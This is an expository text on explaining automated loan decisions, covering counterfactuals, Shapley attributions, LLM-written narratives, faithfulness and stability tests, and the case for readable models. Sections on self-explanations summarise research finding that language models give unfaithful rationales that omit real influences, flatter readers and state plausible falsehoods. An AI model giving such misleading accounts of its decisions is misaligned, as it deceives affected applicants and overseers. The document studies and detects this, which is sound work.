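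A counterfactual can be necessary for a challenge to a decision without being sufficient. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests used in hiring for low-skill service jobs. Behm could hardly blame the tests unless better results would have got him an interview. Even then, he had to show that his illness had lowered his results and that it was irrelevant to the work.

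Explanations can also help someone find overruling evidence. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that it would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He learns from the counterfactual that the model relied on his diet, but he needs some medical knowledge to see that his diagnosis makes this misleading in his case.

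The main difficulty is getting the right counterfactual. Many are true at once, and software that returns the closest one may leave out the one that matters. A rejected job applicant might learn that he would have been accepted with one more year of experience, but not that he would also have been accepted if he were of a different race. Huang and Grote think he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even though it is a larger change by the software's measure. They also warn that a company could deliberately select harmless counterfactuals, since it has little interest in revealing its own errors.

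Counterfactuals chosen as advice are unlikely to help detect discrimination, because advice has to concern things a person can change, such as utilisation, and discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as race or age. An organisation would have to test those characteristics individually and in combination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 possible changes to test for each person.

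Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of their own "what if" questions on the model. Someone who suspects a particular problem can then look for it, and the company no longer decides which answers she sees. The limit is necessary because the answers can leak private information or let someone copy the model. A handful of queries that return scores would reveal most of the loan formula. Many applicants also wouldn't know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know the model and earlier disputes. They accept that this would be expensive.

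To catch data errors, both papers recommend a much simpler method, in which the bank shows the applicant the income, utilisation and late payments it has on file and asks whether they are correct. A counterfactual exposes an error only if it happens to mention the wrong figure. "With utilisation of 20% instead of 70%, we would have approved you" would alert an applicant whose real utilisation was 7%, but "with an income of 105,000" would not.

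## Rationales written by language models

A language model can write each applicant her own paragraph instead of using a list of prepared phrases. The refused applicant might read, "We refused your application mainly because you use 70% of your available credit." Two different kinds of system could produce that sentence. In one, the loan formula refused her and a language model then put the formula's attributions into words. In the other, a language model read her application, refused it and gave a reason.

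If the formula made the decision, the bank can check the sentence against the recorded attributions: −50 for utilisation, −35 for the late payment and −5 for income. If the language model made the decision, the sentence is a *self-explanation*, a language model's rationale for its own decision. The bank then has no attributions to check it against and has to test it by experimenting on the model.

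### Checking a narrative against the attributions

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a system that drafts a narrative, checks it and revises it. For a loan, it would work like this:

1. Software computes the attributions and puts the largest few in a table, with each input's rank, direction and value.
2. A prompt gives the language model this table, the average value of each input, the prediction, and rules on length and format.
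3. The language model writes a draft.
4. A language model reads the draft without seeing the table and lists the rank, direction and value that the draft states for each input.
5. Ordinary code compares this list with the table and reports any mismatch.
6. The language model revises the draft. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the code finds no mismatch or the system reaches its limit on revisions.

Here are two drafts for the refused applicant:

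> *Faithful:* "Your use of credit lowered your score the most. You use 70% of your available credit, while the average applicant uses 30%. Your one late payment was the second most important factor. Your income of 35,000 came third and lowered your score slightly."

> *Unfaithful:* "The main reason for our decision is the late payment on your record. You also use 75% of your available credit, which suggests that you are struggling with debt. Your income of 35,000 counted in your favour but could not make up for this."

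| Input | Attribution table | Faithful draft | Unfaithful draft | Errors in the unfaithful draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 1st, lowered score, 70 | 1st, lowered score, 70 | 2nd, lowered score, 75 | Rank, value |
| Late payment | 2nd, lowered score, 1 | 2nd, lowered score, 1 | 1st, lowered score, 1 | Rank |
| Income | 3rd, lowered score, 35 | 3rd, lowered score, 35 | 3rd, raised score, 35 | Direction |

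The code finds four errors, two of them from a single swap of ranks. It misses the remark that she is struggling with debt, because the table has nothing to compare it with. One of He and Martens' football narratives similarly describes a team's 22 fouls as "likely reflecting a lack of discipline", which the attributions don't show. In a refusal letter, a guess like this about the applicant's character could do more harm than a wrong rank. The code also accepts vague wording. If a draft says "high use of credit" without a number, He and Martens count the value as correct, so a bank should require exact figures.

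He and Martens tested the system on 100 narratives about cases from five datasets, including German loans, exam results and stroke risk. They deliberately started from the worst of four batches of drafts, in which about 30 narratives contained an error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of narratives with errors fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. The feedback named only the input and the type of error, so the model had to look up the correct figure itself. Two weaker models, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, still had 21 and 23 narratives with errors after two revisions with the same feedback. When code added the correction to the feedback, these numbers fell to 5 and 12.

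In a longer test with up to nine revisions, most models stopped improving after the second. Most of the narratives that still failed were false alarms, in which the draft was arguably correct but the extraction step had misread it. Ranks were a particular problem, because a reader can't easily tell which effect is larger when a draft calls one "slight" and the next "minor". Having five language models vote on the extraction helped in most cases but made the results worse for DeepSeek-V3.2, which extracted more accurately than the models that outvoted it. A solution that takes less computation is to have the draft state the order explicitly, as the faithful example does with "second most important".

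Attempts to improve the style undid much of this progress. When He and Martens added a model call that suggested ways to make the text flow better, 25 to 28 of the 100 narratives still had errors after two revisions with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some suggestions grouped the favourable factors together, so the factors were no longer in ranked order. Others changed the direction of an effect because it seemed to contradict common sense.

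Longer narratives contain more errors. After two revisions, GPT-5 got 97% of ranks right with four factors but only 83% with eight factors. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant, and keeping to four should also help accuracy.

### Error rates without revision

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured the errors in single drafts. They trained tree ensembles on four datasets: German loan applications from the 1970s, a survey of Saudi employees, records of Portuguese school students and data on American law students. From each dataset, they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction and linked each prediction to a decision, such as refusing a loan or a promotion. Five language models explained the three largest attributions for each person. The table shows the percentage of stated values, directions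 and ranks that were correct.

| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank | Direction, German loans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the two most expensive models, made the fewest errors. The differences matter more for a whole narrative than for a single factor. If errors were independent, a narrative with three factors would have all its directions right 96% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 36% with GPT-4o mini. The percentages depend on an extraction step, which was fully correct for 94 of the 100 narratives the researchers checked by hand.

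Of the errors in direction, 86% presented a favourable fact as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions a *plausible falsehood*. For example, the applicant with 599 points used only 25% of his credit, which raised his score. "We refused your application because you already use a quarter of your credit" would sound sensible to him but have the direction wrong.

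This happens most easily when a favourable value sounds bad. In the German data, having no current account, no known savings or a credit history labelled "critical" counted in an applicant's favour. These three values accounted for 43% of the errors in direction on that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases. Van den Bulck and colleagues conclude that the language model's expectations override the attributions in its prompt.

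These are often the cases where the reader most needs an accurate account. A credit analyst might suspect a fault in the data or the model if she learned that a "critical" history had raised someone's score. If the narrative reversed the direction of this effect, she would not see the problem.

Language models also invent reasons when the prompt doesn't supply any. The student model assigned remedial classes to anyone with at least a 10% predicted risk of failing, so students could be selected despite mostly favourable records. For a third of the selected students, the three largest attributions were all favourable. Two of the language models described these strengths as weaknesses. One narrative for students who had never failed a class included the sentence "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". A bank can avoid this by selecting the principal reasons first and giving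 the language model only factors that lowered the score.

Another way to reduce errors is to have the language model write less of the text. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) describe a system that explains predictions of death for patients with acute heart failure. Ordinary code writes the sections that list the main factors, with their values and directions, and a language model combines them with the patient's notes and medical reference material. In 30 narratives generated from the same data, the factors mentioned made up 94% of the total size of the main attributions. But the language model still added information that the system hadn't given it.

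A second language model rated these narratives and a plain text version of the SHAP values on a scale from 0 to 1. The narratives scored higher for plausibility (0.85 compared with 0.71) but about the same for faithfulness (0.76 and 0.75). These model ratings don't show what clinicians would think.

### Unequal errors between groups

A language model can make the same mistake about everyone with a certain feature value and still treat groups unequally, because some groups have that value more often. In the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated more experience as better. In the sample, 53% of women and 26% of men had one to five years of experience. As a result, the model's narratives correctly described whether the most important factor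 counted for or against the employee for 37% of women and 70% of men.

To find the cause, Van den Bulck and colleagues changed only the personal characteristics in the prompt. When they relabelled young employees as older, the accuracy for that group fell only from 34% to 32%. The errors came from the work experience, so hiding employees' ages wouldn't have prevented them. Hiding personal characteristics also made GPT-4o mini more likely to replace an employee's real value with one that was common among successful employees. For employees with outside job offers, it did so in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included characteristics such as age and gender, and in 20 of 38 when the prompt omitted them.

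Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences of this kind, because they made so few errors. But they treated groups differently in what they mentioned and in their tone. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained rejections from law school, 38% of its narratives for non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part, compared with 12% of those for white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced the 38% to 10%. The statements were true, but they took up space in narratives limited to 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants covered 15% of the less important factors when the prompt included race, and 28% when it didn't.

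GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than girls in the student data, and relabelling girls as boys removed the difference. A check of ranks, directions and values can't detect this difference in tone, because every fact in the narrative may be correct.

Withholding characteristics such as race and gender removed most of the differences in content and tone. Even then, only the two most accurate models showed no significant difference between groups. With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences. Banks that run a small model on their own computers to protect applicants' data may have to accept more errors, or check every narrative and replace any that fail with prepared phrases.

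### Testing a model's account of its own decision

Now suppose the bank drops its formula and has a language model decide on loans. The model refuses an applicant and writes that her utilisation is too high. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt such self-explanations. The model generates the explanation the same way as any other text, without access to a record of how it reached the decision. Asking for an explanation can change the decision. Language models also tend to write what people want to hear, and can write a coherent justification for a wrong answer.

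Researchers test self-explanations by changing the input. Suppose the applicant's file includes a note that says, "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one." The test has three steps:

1. The model decides on the application with the note and gives its reasons.
2. The model decides on the same application without the note.
3. If the decision changes, the note mattered, so a faithful rationale has to mention it. If the decision stays the same, a rationale that blames the note is unfaithful.

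This line of research goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), that paper showed that models interpret evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seem predetermined. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) examined the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many newer models write before answering, to see whether models mention cues that influence their answers.

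Hase and Potts use cues such as the user's own opinion, a supposed expert's view and a leaked answer key. Another language model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would have answered without the cue. They score these predictions with the formula

> √(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly cleared)

Suppose the manager's note changes 40 of 100 loan decisions. The rationales cite it as a reason in 10 of those 40, and wrongly cite it in three of the other 60. The score is √(0.25 × 0.95), or about 0.49. If the rationales never mentioned the note, they would be right about the 60 unaffected decisions, which is 60% accuracy, but the score would be zero.

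Hase and Potts then trained models to write reasoning that makes these predictions easier. For gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, the score rose by 35 points out of 100. Telling the model how the test worked or having it reason for longer helped less. But predictions about ordinary related questions improved by only 2 points, and the gains didn't carry over to cues against an answer. A bank that trained its model to disclose the influence of a manager's recommendation to approve would have to test separately whether it discloses the influence of a recommendation to refuse.

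### Are larger models more faithful?

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models explain their own answers more faithfully. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to classify a text, either a film review or a pair of sentences in which one might follow from the other, and then to edit it as little as possible so that the model's own answer would change. An explanation counted as faithful if the model did change its answer on reading the edited text. The share of faithful explanations rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

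Hase and Potts, in contrast, found that larger models were no more faithful before the special training. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. To pass Kalyvas and colleagues' test, a model has to find an edit that changes its answer. On film reviews, this may show little self-knowledge, since rewriting a glowing review as a scathing one will change the answer of almost any competent classifier. Hase and Potts' test requires a model to mention an influence that it could easily leave out, and a bank can't assume that a larger model will do this.

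Prompts can also make explanations more plausible but less faithful. In one condition, Kalyvas and colleagues had the models identify the main reasons for their answer and then edit those parts of the text. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as evidence, but they changed the models' own answers less often. A reviewer who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have chosen the worse prompt.

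### Attributions and self-explanations compared

Researchers can also apply the methods from the section on feature attribution to language models, by removing parts of a text and measuring how the answer changes. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared such attributions with self-explanations. They gave three small language models 1,204 questions about encyclopedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each model would answer a different question about the same passage, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

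| Explanation shown | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The model's reason, given after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attributed evidence, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

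Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but this is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the *other* models' answers, it still added 18.2 points on average. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that would help predict any model's answers, such as that the passage doesn't answer a certain question. The reasoning helped more in predicting Llama's own answers, which suggests that it also contains something specific to Llama.

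A reason given after the answer helped very little, yet a bank gets this kind of reason if it asks a model for a decision and then asks why. Rewriting the attributed evidence as a fluent sentence also helped much less than quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template. Single words did poorly too, but that probably matters less for loans, because "utilisation 70" is informative by itself and a word taken from a paragraph often isn't.

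### What the tests can miss

Testing only whether the final decision changes can miss real influences. The loan formula would still refuse the applicant if only her late payment were removed or only her utilisation were average, so neither fact would appear to matter, although together they account for almost the whole gap. If a language model decided similarly, a faithful rationale that named both facts would fail the test. A better test would measure how the probability of refusal changes, and would alter facts in pairs as well as one at a time.

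Another problem, which Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, is that a language model can give different answers to the same input, and removing a comma can change the result. If the model refuses an application in 14 of 20 identical runs, one approval after the bank removes the manager's note is weak evidence that the note affected the decision. The bank would have to run the altered application 20 times too, and test trivial edits for comparison. The model may also fill in deleted information from what it learned in training, which can leave its answer unchanged.

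### Using these texts in a live system

Narratives of attributions are suitable for live use if the system checks each one before anyone sees it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend tightly constrained prompts, a fixed output structure and a verification step. For the loan letter, the bank could insert the numbers and directions with code, forbid claims about the applicant's character or circumstances, and leave race, gender and similar characteristics out of the prompt. If a draft still fails the check after two revisions, the bank can send the prepared phrases instead.

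Research on these systems has concentrated on accuracy, so a bank has to measure the delay on its own equipment. It can estimate the delay roughly from the number of model calls. A draft and its check take two calls, and each revision adds two more. If each call takes two seconds, a narrative that passes its first check is ready after four seconds, and one that needs two revisions is ready after twelve. That is far too slow to accompany a fraud score, but a clerk could see the contribution bars immediately and the text later.

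Self-explanations need most of their testing before release. The bank can prepare applications with known changes, such as an added recommendation or a different name, and measure how often the rationales mention the effect of those changes. It can repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes. During live use, it can also change the fact that a rationale names and run the model again. This may expose a false reason, but it can't reveal an influence that the rationale left out.

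Good results on such a test don't prove that a particular rationale is true. American lenders have to state the factors they actually considered, so they shouldn't rely on the model's own explanation alone for the principal reasons in a refusal letter. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating these texts as arguments for a person to weigh. For example, a language model could list the evidence for and against approving a loan, and the loan officer would then decide.

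## Faithfulness, stability and disagreement between methods

A figure such as −50 for utilisation needs testing as much as a language model's paragraph does, even though it looks more solid. Nobody has a list of correct attributions for a model made of hundreds of trees, so researchers change the inputs and check whether the score changes as the explanation implies.

### Tests without an answer key

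DeYoung and colleagues introduced two tests for explanations that name a few important inputs. One deletes the named inputs and the other keeps nothing else. With *s* for the model's support for its decision, the measures are:

> Comprehensiveness = s(all inputs) − s(all inputs except the named ones)
>
> Sufficiency = s(all inputs) − s(the named inputs alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the inputs that mattered weakens the decision, and low sufficiency, because those inputs support the decision by themselves. DeYoung and colleagues designed the tests for text, where *s* is the probability of the predicted class. For the refused applicant, *s* can be the 90 points she lost, and deleting a field can mean replacing its value with the average applicant's.

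| Input named | Points lost without it | Comprehensiveness | Points lost with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 30 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Late payment | 45 | 45 | 25 | 65 |

Both tests favour naming utilisation here, but they can conflict. Suppose another bank subtracts 25 points if either its own records or a credit bureau shows a late payment, and 15 points for high utilisation. An applicant with all three marks against her loses 40 points. Deleting the entry in the bank's records changes nothing, because the bureau still reports the late payment, while deleting her utilisation restores 15 points, so comprehensiveness favours naming utilisation. But the entry alone subtracts 25 points and utilisation alone only 15, so sufficiency favours naming the entry.

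*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals also occur with a third measure, *infidelity*. This test makes many changes to the inputs and averages the squared difference between the score change the attributions predict and the actual change. The result depends on which changes the test makes. Resetting only the refused applicant's utilisation raises her score by 60, and resetting only her late payment raises it by 45. LIME's values from the earlier example (−56 and −41) are off by 4 points each time, and the Shapley values (−50 and −35) are off by 10. If the test resets all three fields together, the Shapley values are exact and LIME is off by 12.

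All three measures feed the model altered cases, some of which couldn't exist, so a poor result may come from how the model handles strange inputs rather than from a poor explanation. A test called Remove and Retrain avoids this by training a new model without the inputs listed in the explanation and measuring how much accuracy it loses. But the result describes the new model. If the original relied entirely on the bank's record of late payments and the bureau holds the same information, the new model will use the bureau's record, lose no accuracy and make the bank's record look unimportant.

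Researchers can also test explanations on a problem whose structure they know. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, generated data from a system of five variables, trained a small neural network on it and checked whether explanations ranked the variables by their true influence. Integrated Gradients came close, with a rank correlation of 0.894. But they knew only the structure of the data, and the network might have learned something else. Even a fully known model can have more than one correct explanation. The loan formula is three lines of arithmetic, and −50 and −56 are both correct for utilisation, under different definitions. A known formula is most useful for catching plain errors, such as credit given to an input that the formula doesn't contain.

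Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who picks a test should justify three choices: which altered cases to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They apply this to a US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons in refusal notices, and find that the legal setting supports some of the method's choices and leaves others open. If the refused applicant's notice is supposed to explain why she missed the pass mark, the deletion test should reset fields to the values of people who just passed. Resetting the late payment then restores 45 points and resetting utilisation restores 40, so the late payment ranks higher.

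### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. When comparing explanations, the interviewees looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Few cared whether the sizes of the numbers matched, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

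Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures of agreement, which the refused applicant's two sets of Shapley values can illustrate. Against the average applicant, the values are −50 for utilisation, −35 for the late payment and −5 for income. Against the just-approved applicant, they are −30, −35 and −6.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top two | Inputs on both lists | 2 of 2 |
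| Sign agreement, top two | Inputs on both lists with the same sign | 2 of 2 |
| Rank agreement, top two | Inputs on both lists at the same rank | 0 of 2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of inputs in the same order | 2 of 3 |

They then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, contains seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order for some defendants. Sampling error can't fully explain this, because KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 subsets of the inputs and the other sampling methods ran until their results settled. Disagreement was greater on German loan data with 20 features, and greater still on news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words at the same rank. But on photographs divided into large regions, LIME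 and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top regions.

Some of the conflict arises because methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value, but agreement between the two pairs was poor. This is unsurprising, because a gradient shows what a small change in an input would do, while a gradient multiplied by a distance shows how much the input has contributed since some starting point. The range of cases also matters. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) shows that a simple formula fitted around one case can slope upwards or downwards depending on how wide a range it covers.

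Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations to find out how they choose between them. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts in which it appeared, and the method that multiplies gradients by inputs in 7%. They usually justified a choice by a method's theory or publication date (33%), by its fit with their intuition (32%) or by a habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data (23%). Choosing an explanation because it fits intuition treats plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way of resolving them. These 12 people make up the paper's widely quoted figure of 86%.

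*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it. This could give users more consistent explanations. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so the trained model's explanations still need the faithfulness tests.

### Stability under small changes

An explanation that changes when nothing important has changed is hard to act on. Sengupta and colleagues' *Explanation Reliability Index* requires attributions to stay nearly the same in four situations:

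- *Noise*: someone alters the inputs very slightly.
- *Redundancy*: two inputs carry the same information.
- *Model updates*: the model changes a little through further training.
- *Mild shifts*: the data change slightly, or time passes.

For each situation, the software measures the average distance Δ between the old and new attributions and computes

> Reliability = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Suppose an applicant with the same income and one late payment has utilisation of 61, and a rounding correction lowers it to 60, which removes the joint penalty. Her Shapley value for utilisation moves from −41 to −30, and the value for the late payment moves from −35 to −25. If the distance is the sum of these movements, Δ is 21 and reliability is 0.05. But her score also rose by 21 points, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that. If the bank measured scores in hundreds of points, the same correction would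 give a reliability of 0.83, so reliability values can be compared only when scores use the same scale.

The redundancy test is also strict. It drops one of two duplicate inputs and compares the other's attribution with what a single input would get. A method that splits −35 equally between two copies of the late payment fails because the remaining copy shows −17.5, even though the two bars correctly add up to −35.

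Sengupta and colleagues measured these drifts for forecasts of Norwegian electricity demand, among other tasks. Lower numbers mean more stable attributions.

| Method | Noise | Redundancy | Time | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Random numbers | 6.36 | 5.65 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

The random numbers, included as a worst case, look more stable than either method over time and after model updates. On another task, recognising physical activities, SHAP has a negative drift after model updates, which is impossible for an average distance. The researchers' own method has zero drift everywhere by design. These results support the claim that common attributions can change a good deal, but they are a poor basis for ranking methods. More generally, Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer that gives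 everyone the same attributions would be useless despite scoring a perfect 1.

A bank can run a simpler check by varying each applicant's income and utilisation within rounding error, setting aside the cases where the score moves noticeably, and counting how often the top reasons change in the rest.

### The impossibility theorem

A clerk who sees −50 for utilisation may want to know whether a slightly lower figure would help the applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024, prove that common attributions can't answer such questions better than guessing unless the user knows more about the model. The theorem has four conditions:

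- The method is *complete*, another word for the efficiency property of Shapley values: its attributions add up to the full gap from the reference.
- The method is *linear*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The class of possible models is rich. It includes models that behave in any chosen way near the applicant's value and follow a few straight lines elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.
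- The reference population includes values outside that neighbourhood.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. Plain gradients and LIME are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Three models with utilisation as their only input show why the theorem holds. The reference person's utilisation is 30, and the applicant's is 70.

| Model | Score at 30 | Score at 70 | Attribution | Near 70, as utilisation rises |
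|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 580 | 530 | −50 | The score falls |
| B | 580 | 530 | −50 | The score rises |
| C | 500 | 530 | +30 | The score falls, exactly as in A |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but lowering utilisation slightly would help under A and hurt under B. Models A and C respond identically to any small change in the applicant's data, yet their attributions have opposite signs. The proof shows more generally that, for any attribution and any two kinds of behaviour near the applicant, one model has that attribution with the first behaviour and another has it with the second. A rule that uses only the attribution to tell the two behaviours apart must give the same answer for both models, so it is right about one exactly as often as it is wrong about the other. Its guaranteed success rates on the two kinds of model therefore add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip also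 achieves.

This is a worst-case result, and real models may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied a family of simple curves with randomly chosen coefficients, and found that the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tables, including data on credit approvals, and three sets of images. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images. The experiments didn't include tree ensembles, the usual choice for loans, though models like A and B are as easy to build from steps as from slopes.

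Despite the theorem, −50 still correctly describes the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, which is what a list of principal reasons draws on. But it doesn't reliably predict how the score would respond to a change in the input. In a linear model, attributions do show the direction of every change. A gradient shows the effect of very small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the input and running the model again. If the output can't change faster than the input, and an analyst wants to know whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%, their formula implies that five random trials detect such sensitivity at least 92% of the time. For ten inputs that change together, reaching that rate takes about 20,000 trials. The clerk's question takes one trial, which shows that the refused applicant would score 560 with utilisation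 of 60 instead of 70.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Training usually produces one of many models that would have performed about equally well. Researchers call the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Suppose that, in a bank's data, credit utilisation always equals the share of an applicant's cards that are near their limit. One model could subtract points for utilisation, and another could subtract the same number of points for the share of cards. Each applicant would get the same score from both models, but faithful explanations of the two models would give different reasons for it.

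*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review, reports that models in such sets often produce conflicting attributions. To trace the cause, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data or which connections were temporarily switched off during training. They compared the inputs ranked most important in models that gave the same answer for a case. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the least overlap in these inputs. These tables covered speech sounds, digits and waveforms, so the size of the effect for loans is unknown.

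Correlated inputs make the problem worse. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, found that importance rankings were unstable after retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete all at once. If one good model relies more on income and another more on the debt ratio, using the same ranking for both misdescribes one of them, unless the two inputs are ranked as tied. The proof applies to global rankings, which average over many people.

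Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging attributions over at least 25 models and reporting ties. That suits a scientist who wants to know which inputs matter in general, but not a refusal notice, because the applicant is entitled to the factors that the lender's own model scored, and the other models had no part in her refusal. Caraker and colleagues also warn that the stated reason is a "coin flip", but this applies to the choice of model, and the reason is definite once the lender has chosen one. The lender could also make its decisions with the average of many models, and an averaged explanation would then describe the system that decided. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that such averages give more similar explanations than single models do.

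### The argument for readable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. The argument runs:

1. Explanations computed after training are often unfaithful or unstable.
2. In a high-stakes decision, such an explanation can hide an error and gives the person affected nothing firm to challenge.
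3. A readable model avoids this, because the calculation that people read is the one that decides.
4. For most of these decisions, some readable model predicts about as well as the best opaque one.
5. Organisations should therefore use readable models for them.

The first premise is too broad if it covers every method. Exact Shapley values are computed from the model's own outputs and are correct answers to a defined question. But readers mistake them for answers to other questions, as the impossibility theorem shows.

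Most of the dispute is about accuracy. Krishna and colleagues' tests don't support the common view, which they state themselves, that complex models often predict better. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, was right 84% of the time, the same as a neural network and slightly more than two tree ensembles. On the German loan data, it reached 74%, compared with 75%, 70% and 69% for the three opaque models. These were small datasets, and better tuning might have helped the complex models. More recently, ViaSHAP and ShapPFN, the networks that output their own attributions, predicted about as well at their best as comparable models without built-in attributions. Both are still neural networks inside, so these results show how built-in attributions affect accuracy but not how full readability would affect it.

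There is also a theoretical reason to expect good readable models. Apicella and colleagues cite work by Semenova and others which found that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models, and that noisy data tend to enlarge the set. Loan data are probably noisy, because repayment depends on illness, job loss and other events that no application form records. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for loans, but to find out whether it holds for a particular bank, the bank has to train both kinds of model and compare them on the same past applicants. If the opaque model decides an additional 1% of 10,000 cases correctly, using the readable model means 100 more wrong decisions.

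The third premise is that people understand what they can read. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. Readable models also have equally good alternatives, so the reasons they state aren't unique. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), researchers can list all of these alternatives, known as the Rashomon set, for small decision trees, additive models and scoring systems. A bank that does this can at least see how many of them would have approved a given applicant.

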